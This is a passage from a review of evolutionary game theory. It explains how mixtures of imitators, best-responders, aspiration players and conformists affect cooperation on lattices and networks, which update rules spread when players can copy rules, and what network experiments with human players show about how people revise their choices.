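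In snapshots of the lattice at T = 1, cooperators still form compact clusters when 10 per cent of players use the logit rule, but these clusters have dissolved when 70 per cent do. Amaral and Javarone conclude that cooperating logit players spread across the lattice and keep the imitators from forming protective clusters, while defecting imitators invade both logit and imitating cooperators.

The payoffs suggest that the logit players' defections do more of the damage. A logit player in the middle of a cluster, with four cooperating neighbours, earns 4T if it defects, while each of those neighbours earns 3, provided their other neighbours cooperate.

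| T | Chance that the logit player chooses defection | What it earns by defecting | Chance that an imitating neighbour who picks it copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.000006 | 2.8 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.0003 | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.6 | Almost 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | Almost 1 |
| 1.02 | 0.69 | 4.08 | Almost 1 |

At T = 0.7, logit players rarely defect inside a cluster, and their neighbours seldom copy them when they do. As T approaches 1, they defect more often, and any imitator who picks one of them copies the defection. But imitators almost never copy a logit player who cooperates among defectors, because at S = 0 it earns 0 while the defectors beside it earn T.

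At T = 1, a logit player earns the same from either action whatever its neighbours do, so it cooperates half the time. If cooperation in the mixed population is below one half, the imitators must account for the whole shortfall. Amaral and Javarone's counts are consistent with this, since the number of defecting imitators rises as the share of logit players goes from 0 to 20 per cent, even though there are fewer imitators in total.

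Amaral and Javarone found the same dip on every other network they tried. On a triangular lattice, it covered T from 0.95 to 1.25, again around the point where cooperation collapses among imitators. On random and scale-free networks with an average of 2.7 links per player, it appeared near T = 1. The scale-free result is notable because hubs usually give cooperating imitators strong support. They also cite an earlier study of public goods games in which cooperation dropped when imitators shared the population with win-stay-lose-shift players.

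### Does the result depend on S = 0?

In most of the prisoner's dilemma region, a mixture of imitators and logit players cooperates about as much as the weighted average of the two pure populations. Amaral and Javarone made this comparison over the whole plane of games, using a mixture with 20 per cent logit players. The difference was close to zero in nearly all of the prisoner's dilemma and harmony regions, except near the line S = 0. When S is well below 0, cooperation disappears from this lattice under either rule, so mixing the rules cannot reduce it further.

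In the stag hunt, by contrast, cooperation in the mixed population fell as much as 0.8 below the weighted average at some points along the line S = T − 1, where the risk-dominant action changes, and rose 0.2 above it at others. If the imitators, who make up four fifths of the population, would all cooperate on their own and the logit players would all defect, the weighted average is 0.8. Full cooperation in the mixed population is then 0.2 above the average, and full defection is 0.8 below it. So the logit players seem to join the imitators in cooperating in some stag hunts and to lead them to defect in others, despite being only a fifth of the population.

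The two kinds of player behave differently at the borders of clusters. If S is a little below T − 1, a logit player at a kink usually defects, whereas an imitator there may copy a better-earning cooperator from inside the cluster. The two kinds therefore push the border in different directions, and a small change in T or S can determine which way it moves. In the snowdrift game, the differences were smaller and not always in the same direction.

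So the dip in the weak prisoner's dilemma is a special case, but a minority can overturn the result of imitation outside that game too. The largest effects occur in a game where S is well below 0.

### Aspiration players as steady neighbours

*Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (Takesue, 2019) replaced the logit players with aspiration players and added mutation, meaning random changes of strategy. Each of the 10,000 players plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours, and all revise their strategies at once. The noise is again K = 0.1.

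In most cases, the aspiration players lowered cooperation below the weighted average, much as logit players do. Mutation made this worse. With T = 1.05 and an aspiration of 0.5 per neighbour, when mutation was more frequent, fewer aspiration players were enough to suppress cooperation, because mutation and aspiration players both break up clusters. Mutation reduced cooperation most in populations made up mainly of imitators, while those with many aspiration players were less affected because mutual defection left these players dissatisfied, so some always went back to cooperating.

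The outcome reversed when one revision in ten was random and the aspiration was only 0.1 per neighbour. Cooperation was then often more than 10 percentage points above the weighted average, and imitators cooperated considerably more than they did without aspiration players.

The difference lies in how easily a cooperator is satisfied. When S = 0, a cooperator earns 1 for each cooperating neighbour, and the aspiration player compares this total with 8A.

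| Cooperating neighbours | Chance that a cooperator switches, A = 0.1 | Chance that a cooperator switches, A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | Almost 1 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
| 3 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
| 4 | Almost 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 or more | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

With the lower aspiration, two cooperating neighbours are enough to keep an aspiration player cooperating, and mutation seldom removes both. Nearby imitators then have a neighbour who keeps cooperating while other clusters break up. With the higher aspiration, the same player keeps switching between cooperation and defection. It may cooperate about half the time, but Takesue argues that such an unsteady partner gives imitators no support.

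This rescue may also depend on S being 0, the only value Takesue tested. With the flatmates' payoffs, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, a cooperator on this lattice would need four cooperating neighbours to reach a total of 0.8, while a defector would need only one. Low aspirations would then make defectors at least as likely as cooperators to keep their strategy. The comparison also starts from a population of imitators in which mutation has already destroyed cooperation, so the aspiration players have plenty of room to increase cooperation and little of it to disrupt.

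### Counterfactual thinkers and a threshold

*Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics* reports a stronger benefit, but in a well-mixed population and a different game. Groups of six, drawn from a population of 50, play a multiplayer stag hunt in which each player can contribute 1 to a common pot. If at least three contribute, the pot is multiplied by 5.5 and shared equally among all six. Otherwise, the contributions are lost.

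When a third player contributes 1, everybody's share rises from 0 to 3 × 5.5/6 = 2.75. Any further contributor gets back only 5.5/6, or about 0.92, of the 1 they put in. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only for a player who expects exactly two others to contribute.

In this model, social learners imitate using the Fermi rule and counterfactual thinkers follow the logit rule, both with K = 0.2. Most of the time, few of the social learners contributed, whereas the counterfactual thinkers kept contributions high. When players imitated but sometimes used counterfactual thinking instead, a fairly small share of counterfactual thinking was enough to raise contributions in the whole population.

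Part of the explanation is that counterfactual thinkers need a smaller initial share of contributors than imitators do for contributions to grow. With these payoffs and a large population, contributing yields a higher payoff than not contributing when between 30 and about 80 per cent of the population contribute. Below 30 per cent, imitators drift back to defection. Counterfactual thinkers choose almost at random when the two actions yield nearly the same payoff, and random choice pushes the share of any minority action up towards one half. Their contributions therefore start to grow once the share is above about 24 per cent, but the same randomness makes them settle at a lower level, about 69 per cent.

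A small population handicaps imitators further. In a population of 50, a contributor can meet one fewer contributor than a defector can, because it cannot meet itself. This lowers the contributor's average payoff, which affects imitators but not players who consider what their own contribution would bring.

According to the same paper, counterfactual thinking makes only a marginal difference without a threshold, when every contribution counts. This does not follow for the payoffs and noise in the main example, where contributing would lower a player's payoff by only about 0.08. With K = 0.2, a counterfactual thinker would still contribute 40 per cent of the time. The two rules produce similar behaviour only if contributing lowers the payoff more or players make fewer mistakes.

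The evidence about minorities is also indirect. Like Amaral and Javarone's equation, the model gives every player the same probability of using each rule, so it has no fixed group of counterfactual thinkers among imitators. The paper's proposed next step is a model with two separate populations.

### Conformists and death-birth players

Conformists ignore payoffs and adopt whichever action most of their neighbours use. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, found that a share of conformists among payoff-driven players strengthens network reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, even though spreading common actions regardless of payoff might be expected to weaken selection.

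The likely reason is the shape of the clusters. On a four-neighbour lattice, a conformist on a straight border has three neighbours playing its own strategy, so it keeps that strategy. A conformist that defects inside a cluster of cooperators has four cooperating neighbours, so it switches back. Conformists thus keep borders straight and close the gaps that logit players open. They do the same for clusters of defectors, but only cooperators benefit, because defectors gain nothing from being together.

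On networks with hubs, the effect of conformity depends on who conforms. *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016) compares populations in which the best-connected players conform with populations in which the least-connected ones do, and finds that cooperation does better in the second case. A hub can set an example for many neighbours if it responds to payoffs, but not if it only copies what most of them are already doing.

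Two groups of payoff-based imitators can also affect each other. In *Dynamic-sensitive cooperation in the presence of multiple strategy updating rules*, Szolnoki and Danku (2018) combined pairwise imitation with the death-birth rule. The outcome in their model depended on how actively players learned, even when all were equally active. A shared change in learning activity mostly changes the speed of evolution when all players use one imitation rule, but it can also change which players have the advantage when the population uses two.

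### Do mixed populations ever settle?

In the simulations above, noisy players never stop switching strategies, although the share of cooperators becomes steady. In a series of papers, Pouria Ramazi and colleagues determined whether players stop switching when there is no noise, for populations of best-responders and imitators who copy the highest earner. In their models, players revise their strategies one at a time and can have different payoffs.

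Imitators can keep switching strategies forever, even without any best-responders. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) shows that imitators in a well-mixed population always settle if they all have prisoner's dilemma payoffs or all have stag hunt payoffs, but may not if some have snowdrift payoffs. In an example with 100 players, the same starting arrangement led either to a stable state or to endless fluctuation between 37 and 63 cooperators, depending on the order in which players revised their strategies.

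Le, Rajaee and Ramazi (2022), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals*, added best-responders, some with stag hunt payoffs and some with snowdrift payoffs. One of their examples contains these players:

| Players | Number | They cooperate if |
|---|---|---|
| Imitators | 14 | The highest earner cooperates |
| Snowdrift payoffs | 9 | Fewer than 26.8 players cooperate |
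| Snowdrift payoffs | 20 | Fewer than 10.3 players cooperate |
| Stag hunt payoffs | 15 | More than 23.5 players cooperate |
| Stag hunt payoffs | 11 | More than 31.5 or 40.8 players cooperate |

Everyone defects at the start. In one run, the 14 imitators and the first nine snowdrift players ended up cooperating, and with 23 cooperators nobody had a reason to change.

In another run, the number of cooperators passed 23.5, and the 15 stag hunt players began cooperating permanently. The population then never settled. With 26 cooperators, the highest payoff is a cooperator's 47.3, while the most successful defector gets 42.9. Any defecting imitator would therefore switch to cooperation, and so would any defector among the nine snowdrift players. Once one of them switches, there are 27 cooperators. The highest payoff is now a defector's 45.7, against 44.2 for the most successful cooperator, and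 the number of cooperators is above the snowdrift players' threshold of 26.8. Imitators and snowdrift players who cooperate would now switch to defection, which brings the number back to 26.

The population could rest only at a number of cooperators between 26 and 27. Le and colleagues give another example, a population of 68 players that has no resting state and keeps moving between about 26 and 30 cooperators.

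They also show why, when such a population does settle, the imitators usually all cooperate or all defect. If some imitators cooperate and others defect, the highest payoff among cooperators must equal the highest among defectors, or one group would copy the other. A change by a single player is usually enough to break this tie.

### Lines, rings and large populations

On networks, the firmest results concern coordination games. Hasheminejad and Ramazi (2023), in *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics*, proved that any mixture of imitators and best-responders settles on a line or a ring. Their argument for a line has three steps:

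1. Divide the line into sections, where a section is a run of neighbours who all use the same action. A player whose neighbours both do the same as it does never switches under either rule. No new section can therefore appear inside an existing one, and the number of sections can only fall or stay the same.
2. Once the number is constant, only the borders can move. If a border has moved one way, it can't move back, because the section that grew gives its members at least as much support as before.
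3. The line is finite, so every border must eventually stop.

The borders on a ring cannot keep moving round for ever. That would require every player to switch in both directions while facing one neighbour playing each strategy, and a best-responder never does this. The only other case is a ring made up entirely of imitators, and earlier work had already shown that such populations settle. The proof extends to trees whose branching points are at least three links apart. It does not cover lattices, because every player there has more than two neighbours.

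Sakhaei and colleagues showed that some order of revisions always leads such a population to rest. A simulation that picks players at random will eventually pick them in that order, so the population settles with probability one. For other networks, it is still unknown whether some contrived order could keep the population from ever settling.

Another restriction matters more for social dilemmas. Hasheminejad and Ramazi assume that players always earn more when their actions match than when they don't, so both T and S must be below 0 on the scale used here. In the stag hunt, T is above 0, so a defector earns more against a cooperator than the 0 it earns against another defector. The theorem therefore covers the choice between two messaging apps, but not the stag hunt.

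*From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) suggests that endless fluctuation is less important in large, well-mixed populations. Its conformists and nonconformists are best-responders with stag hunt and snowdrift payoffs, not players who copy the majority. As the population grows with the proportions of the different players fixed, its path comes closer to that of a continuous model, which always settles. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi proved that the swings in the share of each action shrink to zero with probability one.

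Aghaeeyan and Ramazi consider a community in which people can sign up for a flu shot and cancel again. In it, 69 per cent are imitators, 19 per cent prefer the rarer choice and 12 per cent the common one. With 100 people, enrolment keeps fluctuating around 28.6 per cent, the level at which one group of best-responders is indifferent. With 200 and 400 people, the swings are smaller. Individuals may still change their minds for ever, but the total does not change much. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi infer that large swings in real enrolment probably have an outside cause, such as an outbreak.

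*From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for imitators alone, whose fluctuations are appreciable only in smaller populations. Both results assume that everybody can see the highest earner in the whole population. On a network, imitators see only their neighbours, and a large network consists of many small neighbourhoods. It is not yet known whether the fluctuations also vanish in large networks.

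### When imitators follow the minority

A minority of other learners can overturn the outcome of imitation if imitators copy their actions. On a four-neighbour lattice, a first test is whether a player who acts differently from everyone nearby earns more than its neighbours.

| Game | Lone defector and its cooperating neighbours | Lone cooperator and its defecting neighbours | What imitators copy |
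|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmates (T = 1.5, S = −0.5) | 6 and 2.5 | −2 and 1.5 | Defection |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma (T = 1, S = 0) | 4 and 3 | 0 and 1 | Defection |
| Snowdrift drivers (T = 1.5, S = 0.5) | 6 and 3.5 | 2 and 1.5 | Both |
| Stag hunters (T = 0.5, S = −0.5) | 2 and 2.5 | −2 and 0.5 | Neither |

In the prisoner's dilemma, imitators copy a minority of logit players only when those players defect. The minority can therefore destroy cooperation but can't start it, and it does visible harm only where imitators would have cooperated without it. In the snowdrift game, a single logit player can start cooperation in a population of imitators who all defect. It gains by cooperating alone, and its neighbours copy it because it earns more than they do. In the stag hunt, imitators seldom copy a lone cooperator or a lone defector, so a minority has to influence them at the borders of clusters.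 It has the best chance of doing so close to S = T − 1, where neither action has much of an advantage.

A minority can also change the outcome by keeping its strategy. Takesue's satisfied aspiration players and the conformists help cooperation because they keep cooperating when imitators around them would stop.

How small the minority can be depends on the noise K, which Amaral and Javarone kept at 0.1. At that noise level and T = 0.95, a logit player inside a cluster of cooperators defects with probability 0.12. With K = 0.02, the probability would be about 0.00005, and a few logit players would hardly disturb the cluster. Above T = 1, lower noise does not protect the cluster, because it makes logit players more likely to defect.

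## Which rule spreads when players can also copy rules?

In the mixed populations described so far, the modeller decides how many players use each rule. If players can also copy their neighbours' rules, those numbers become an outcome of the model, and a rule can die out or take over.

### Copying a strategy and copying a rule

*Imitate or innovate* sets imitation against best response on a four-neighbour lattice. Each player has a strategy and a rule, so there are four kinds of player: imitating cooperators, imitating defectors, best-responding cooperators and best-responding defectors. Best response here is the noisy version, the logit rule. Players change in two ways:

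1. They revise their strategy by their own rule.
2. Independently of this, they may take over a neighbour's rule, with the probability that the Fermi function gives. Here d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own, after subtracting from each the cost of the rule that player uses.

Even best responders therefore change rules by imitation, without working out what they would earn under another rule. A rule spreads if its users earn more than neighbours who use the other one, so it can spread even if a whole population of its users would be no better off.

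The model leaves out the prisoner's dilemma. Nearly all players in that game soon defect and earn the same, so only the costs of the rules, or chance, can determine which rule remains.

### Snowdrift: chessboards against clusters

When neither rule has a cost, best responders take over almost the whole snowdrift square, and imitators win only where T is close to 1. This roughly matches what the two kinds of player earn in separate populations. Best responders form a chessboard and earn 2(T + S) on average. Imitators at low T mostly cooperate and earn nearly 4, which is more than best responders earn unless T + S is above 2.

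However, the agreement is only rough. The noise K hardly affects the payoffs in the separate populations, but higher noise shrinks the area in which imitators take over. Mistakes break up the imitators' blocks of cooperators but do little damage to a chessboard pattern.

The winning rule can also change more than once as the payoff S rises. At T = 1.1 and K = 0.1, best responders win at low S, imitators at intermediate S, and best responders again at high S. Imitators lose at low S because too few of them cooperate to support one another. At high S, cooperators in the chessboard pattern, who earn 4S, do nearly as well as any other player.

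The simulations then subtracted 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 from the payoff of each player using best response, with no deduction for imitators and the noise level K at 0.1. These deductions are small compared with the 4 that a player earns under full cooperation, but not compared with the noise. If a best responder and an imitator earn the same from the game, the best responder adopts the imitator's rule with probability 0.62 for a deduction of 0.05, 0.73 for 0.1 and 0.92 for 0.25.

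Imitators gained ground as the cost rose, but not evenly. With a cost of 0.1 and S = 0.8, the winner changed three times as T increased:

| T | Who takes over | What the imitators look like | What decides the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Imitators | Nearly all cooperate | Imitating cooperators support one another and displace cooperators on the chessboard |
| 1.45 | Best responders | Fewer cooperate | Imitating cooperators are weaker, and imitating defectors do not yet earn enough to make up for it |
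| 1.7 | Imitators | About as many cooperate as before | Imitating defectors earn more from the same number of cooperators and displace cooperators on the chessboard |
| 1.9 | Best responders | Few cooperate | Imitating defectors have hardly anybody to exploit, while defectors on the chessboard still have four cooperating neighbours |

Comparing payoffs helps explain the change between T = 1.45 and T = 1.7. A cooperator on the chessboard earns 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, or 3.1 after the cost, regardless of T. An imitating defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2T, which is 2.9 at T = 1.45 and 3.4 at T = 1.7. The defector therefore earns more than the cooperator once T exceeds 1.55.

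At S = 0.5 the winning rule changed only once, from imitation to best response. At S = 0.2 it again changed three times, but for another reason. Above T = 1.5, imitators on their own all defect, so best-responding cooperators no longer have any imitating cooperators to displace. The cost of best response then gives imitators the advantage, until T is so high that the cost hardly matters.

### Stag hunt: the rule goes first

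Imitation does better in the stag hunt, where best responders can't settle into a chessboard pattern of alternating cooperators and defectors. When players can copy either rule, imitators take over in some stag hunt games where a population of only best responders would all defect, and everyone ends up cooperating.

For example, when T = 0.35 and S = −0.7, defection is risk-dominant, so a population of best responders defects, while imitators cooperate. On a straight border between the two groups, the cooperator earns 2.3 and the defector opposite earns 0.35. As a best responder, the defector does not switch to cooperation, because that would earn it −1.1. But if it compares itself with the cooperator, it almost certainly copies that neighbour's rule, because the cooperator earns more. Once it is an imitator, it can copy the cooperation as well.

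Meanwhile, imitating defectors form a thin layer around the cooperators. They earn a little from the cooperators next to them, whereas the best-responding defectors behind them earn nothing, so imitation spreads outwards from this layer too. The layer moves with the border and disappears once the imitating cooperators have taken over.

A small cost for imitation, 0.02, can let all four kinds of player coexist indefinitely. At T = 0.7 and S = −0.5, imitating cooperators displace best-responding defectors in the way just described. Best-responding cooperators then displace imitating cooperators because they avoid this cost. Best-responding defectors displace best-responding cooperators because defection is risk-dominant, and the cycle starts again. If imitation costs much more, imitating defectors can no longer displace best-responding ones, and the cycle stops.

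### Is a fixed cost a fair model of deliberation?

Only the difference between the two costs affects the results, so costs of 0.1 for imitation and 0.2 for best response would give the same outcome as costs of 0 and 0.1. The snowdrift simulations therefore assume that working out one's own best action takes more effort than finding out what a neighbour earns.

That is not obvious for this game, because a neighbour's total payoff depends on people the imitator may never meet, while a best responder only has to count cooperating neighbours. *Imitate or innovate* itself mentions the effort of monitoring others. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, likewise expect best response to need more computation and imitation more information, but leave both demands to future work.

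The deduction for thinking lowers a best responder's payoff by the same amount whichever action they choose, so it doesn't affect their choice. Best responders also never consider whether thinking is worth the effort. The deduction matters only when players compare payoffs with one another, as if everyone could see how much effort a neighbour had put into thinking.

Once the lattice has settled into a chessboard pattern, players still pay to deliberate in every round, even though they reach the same answer each time. Real people would presumably stop deliberating once nothing around them changed. The cost has more of a purpose in a model that Conlisk published in 1980, which Ding and colleagues describe, because the environment there changes, whereas the payoffs on the lattice never do. Some of Conlisk's agents pay a fixed amount to adapt, while others follow a convention for free and lose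 out because it lags behind the changes.

So the cost is best treated as a handicap for testing how robust the advantage of best response is. It gives little indication of how often people would deliberate, especially since raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 changes the shape of the whole diagram and nobody has measured either value.

### Imitation rules in the prisoner's dilemma

Earlier work used coevolution to choose between kinds of imitation. Moyano and Sánchez (2008), in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, reasoned that if cooperation depends on the update rule, modellers should prefer rules that can survive competition. They placed 10,000 players on a four-neighbour lattice and had them play the weak prisoner's dilemma, with two update rules competing at a time. A player who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied that neighbour's update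 rule.

The replicator rule usually displaced unconditional imitation and the Moran rule, even when only a quarter of the players used it at the start. Unconditional imitation did better than the Moran rule. The spread of the replicator rule weakens network reciprocity, because cooperators on this lattice die out at any T above 1 when all players use that rule. When the replicator rule competed with either of the others, cooperation fell nearly to the level of a population that used only the replicator rule.

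Cooperators did better when unconditional imitation competed with the Moran rule. At T = 1.2, Moyano and Sánchez started with 12 per cent unconditional imitators. When players kept their rules, cooperation vanished within about 300 generations. When they could copy rules, everybody became an unconditional imitator and about three quarters cooperated. For T between about 1.25 and 4/3, there was even more cooperation than among unconditional imitators alone, though the Moran players who had caused the increase were gone by the end.

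Moyano and Sánchez suggest that the replicator rule wins because its users seldom copy anybody, and so seldom lose their rule. At each revision, the defector from the earlier comparison of imitation rules copies somebody with probability 0.01 under the replicator rule, but with certainty under either of the other two. To test the idea, they let Moran players revise only once every 100 generations. At T = 1.2, these slow Moran players displaced the replicator players, but those that revised once every ten generations did not.

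Slowness doesn't fully explain the result, since slow unconditional imitators did not drive out normal ones. But it is a reason for caution, because a rule whose users rarely change can spread without serving them well. *Imitate or innovate* avoids this problem because all its players revise their rules in the same way and separately from their strategies.

Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, repeated the contests on networks of 5,000 players with six neighbours on average, ranging from random to scale-free. Only one of the lattice results held everywhere:

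| Contest | Square lattice | Random network | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator against Moran | Replicator wins | Replicator wins | Replicator wins |
| Unconditional imitation against Moran | Unconditional imitation mostly wins | Both survive where cooperation does | Unconditional imitation wins if more than about 60% use it at the start and T is high |
| Replicator against unconditional imitation | Replicator mostly wins | Replicator mostly wins, but some imitators survive around T = 1.3 | Replicator wins at high T, and more imitators survive at low T |

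When two rules survived on random networks, often all the remaining cooperators were unconditional imitators and all the defectors used the other rule. This is probably because an unconditional imitator at the edge of a cluster copies the higher-earning cooperators inside the cluster, while a Moran player there can copy a defector whenever it revises its strategy.

The network also determines whether the spread of the replicator rule harms cooperation. The rule ruins cooperation when it spreads on a lattice, but on scale-free networks it supports more cooperation than unconditional imitation does. Cardillo and colleagues found even more cooperation on scale-free networks when some unconditional imitators survived alongside the replicator players.

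### Conformists and imitators of groups

Players who compare payoffs can also end up adopting a rule that ignores payoffs. Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, used the four-state design with conformists in place of best responders. Players again chose between the rules by comparing payoffs.

Conformists on their own are as likely to end up all defecting as all cooperating. Competition with payoff-driven imitators favours cooperation, because conformist cooperators in a block earn 4 each and their payoff-driven neighbours copy their rule, while conformist defectors in a block earn nothing and nobody copies theirs. At T = 1.4 and S = 0.4, a snowdrift game in which payoff-driven cooperators and defectors would otherwise coexist, every player ended up as a conformist cooperator.

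Full cooperation covered a much larger part of the snowdrift region than under pairwise imitation alone, and a larger part of the stag hunt region. Payoff-driven imitators took over only when T or S was high, where a mixture of cooperators and defectors can earn as much as a block of conformist cooperators. Well inside the prisoner's dilemma region, competition between the rules did not help cooperation, because conformist and payoff-driven cooperators both died out before they could form blocks.

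In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) let three of the earlier rules compete in public goods games with overlapping groups: choosing whom to copy by individual success, by group success, or by both in turn. Players copy the chosen player's rule and behaviour together, and occasionally switch to a random combination of the two.

Under weak selection, in a large population where each player belongs to two groups of four, cooperators are the majority if contributions are multiplied by more than a certain threshold. The paper's approximate formulas give a threshold of 1.6 when everybody copies by group success, 4 when everybody copies by individual success, and about 3.1 when all three rules evolve together. If the whole population forms a single group, cooperation never wins, because there is no other group to compare it with.

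Cooperators were also more likely than defectors to copy by group success, which Wang and colleagues call mutual reinforcement. Copying successful groups tends to keep cooperators cooperating and to convert defectors, so players who do it are more often cooperators. In one network of historians who write together, cooperators with the group rule made up 15.1 per cent of the population, against 12.8 and 12.7 per cent for cooperators with the other two rules.

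This association between a rule and a strategy does not mean that the group rule takes over. Across 16,469 artificial networks, the group rule usually led only marginally where it was the most common, and elsewhere its share could fall well below a third. Cooperators were a minority among the historians as well, at about 41 per cent.

### A rule can spread and make everybody poorer

In some of these contests, the winning rule also yields higher payoffs when everybody uses it. In *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009) let pairwise imitators copy one another's noise level K. On a square lattice, one level took over, and it was close but not identical to the level with the most cooperation and the highest average payoff.

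Other contests end a long way from the best outcome. The following averages come from the payoffs and patterns described above, after subtracting the cost of the rule:

| Game | Rule that takes over | Average payoff under that rule | Average payoff under the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, T = 0.35, S = −0.7 | Imitation over best response | 4 | 0 |
| Snowdrift, T = 1.4, S = 0.4 | Conformity over payoff-driven imitation | 4 | Below 4 |
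| Snowdrift, T = 1.7, S = 0.8, best response costs 0.1 | Imitation over best response | Below 4.9 | About 4.9 |
| Snowdrift, T just above 1.5, S = 0.2, best response costs 0.1 | Imitation over best response | 0 | About 3.3 |

In the third game, imitators could earn as much as players in the chessboard pattern only if nine in ten pairs of neighbours consisted of a cooperator and a defector, which is hardly possible when players copy their neighbours. In the last game, everyone ends up defecting and earning nothing.

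Imitation can still spread at the border when imitators earn nothing among themselves. An imitating defector beside the chessboard earns about 1.5 from a single cooperating neighbour, while that cooperator earns 0.8, or 0.7 after the cost. The cooperator therefore adopts the defector's rule and, now an imitator, soon copies its defection too. Imitators far from the border have nobody left to exploit, but their earnings don't affect this comparison.

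Szolnoki and Danku modeled players who also copy traits that affect how easily strategies pass between them, and found that the trait that spreads is not always the one that best supports cooperation. When players copied how readily others learn, slow learners took over, and cooperation survived where fast learners alone would all have defected. When the trait was persuasiveness, persuasive players took over, although less persuasive players cooperated more in populations of their own. Persuasive defectors invaded the less persuasive cooperators before the cooperators could benefit from cooperating.

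Earning more than others differs from earning more in total even in models without space. Ding and colleagues study firms that all sell the same product and choose how much to produce. More output lowers the price for everybody, so producing less is a form of cooperation. Imitators copy the output of the most profitable firm, and best responders choose the most profitable output given what the others last produced. Firms can also adopt a rule that has earned another firm a high average profit.

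In one example, four firms face a price of 90 minus total output, and producing q units costs q²/2. Best responders each settle at 15 units and earn 337.5. Suppose the firms were imitators instead and one raised its output to 18. Its profit would fall to 324, but the others' would fall further, to 292.5, so they would copy it. Imitators each end up producing 18 units and earning 162.

If firms make mistakes about rules less often than about output, the long-run outcome is either all best responders, each producing 15 units, or all imitators, each producing 18. It is surprising that best responders can last, because imitators earn more in a mixed industry. For example, if one of four imitators switches to best response, it cuts its output to 12 units and earns 216, while the other three each earn 270.

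Best response can still spread from there, because firms compare average profits over the time they have used their rule. If the imitators have spent two rounds at 162, their average is 198, less than the newcomer's 216. If firms compared only the latest round, as players do in the lattice models, the imitators would see no reason to switch.

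## How do people revise their choices in network experiments?

In a network experiment, volunteers take the place of the simulated players and earn real money. They play the same game for many rounds and use the same action against all their neighbours in a given round. Researchers don't give them an update rule and have to infer one from their choices. The experiments described here all use the prisoner's dilemma or its weak form, so they provide no evidence about how people revise their choices in the stag hunt or the snowdrift game.

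### Copying probabilities from 5,760 decisions

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, recruited 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn. The students played in groups of 16, with each group arranged on a four-by-four lattice whose opposite edges were joined. A player's game with each of their four neighbours paid 30 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for mutual defection, 40 cents for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. This is the flatmates' game, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 on the common scale. After each of 25 rounds, players saw their own action and payoff and those of their four neighbours.

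In fifteen groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other ten, the software moved everybody to a new position every round. Cooperation began at about 70 per cent in both kinds of group and fell at a similar rate, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

The 240 players with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions to keep or change their action. In 1,445 of these, all four neighbours had just done the same as the player, so no pure imitation rule could produce a switch. Cooperators still switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, although a defector among four defectors gave up 40 cents by cooperating. The figure for cooperators is less certain because it comes from only 45 decisions.

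In the remaining 4,315 decisions, at least one neighbour had acted differently. Traulsen and colleagues subtracted the player's payoff from that of the best-earning of these neighbours and counted how often players switched at each payoff difference. People switched more often when the neighbour had earned more, and a Fermi curve with selection intensity β = 1.2 described the general trend.

With payoffs in euros, this corresponds to a noise level K of about 4 on the common scale, where one unit is worth 20 cents. Amaral and Javarone used K = 0.1 in their simulations. A player whose neighbour earned 40 cents more would have a 62 per cent chance of switching under the fitted curve, but would be practically certain to switch with K = 0.1.

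Cooperators and defectors also switch at different rates, which a single curve fitted to both doesn't show. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two separately, a cooperator who had earned as much as the best defector nearby switched about 53 per cent of the time, but a defector who had earned as much as the best cooperator nearby switched only 31 per cent. The Fermi function used in most models gives 50 per cent for both.

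*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* attributes the lack of clusters to players spontaneously switching strategies. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary by Helbing and Yu, adds that this holds for the time spans that experiments can cover. A lattice of 16 players also leaves little room for a cluster, so the next experiment used a larger lattice and ran longer.

### Imitation or coincidence?

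Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, followed Nowak and May's original model as closely as they could. They put 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10 cents, and everything else paid nothing, which gives a weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.43. They labelled the actions blue and yellow in the instructions and showed players their neighbours' actions and payoffs after each round.

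The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds with new neighbours every round, then 58 rounds with fixed neighbours in a new arrangement. In the first part, cooperation started above 50 per cent and fell to about 20 per cent within about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20 per cent while the neighbours kept changing. In the last part, it rose to 32 per cent and then fell back.

Grujić and colleagues also simulated unconditional imitation on the same lattice with the same payoffs. The simulated players ended with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation, depending on how they started, and never with 20 per cent cooperation. Yet more than 70 per cent of the participants' choices matched the action of the best earner in their neighbourhood.

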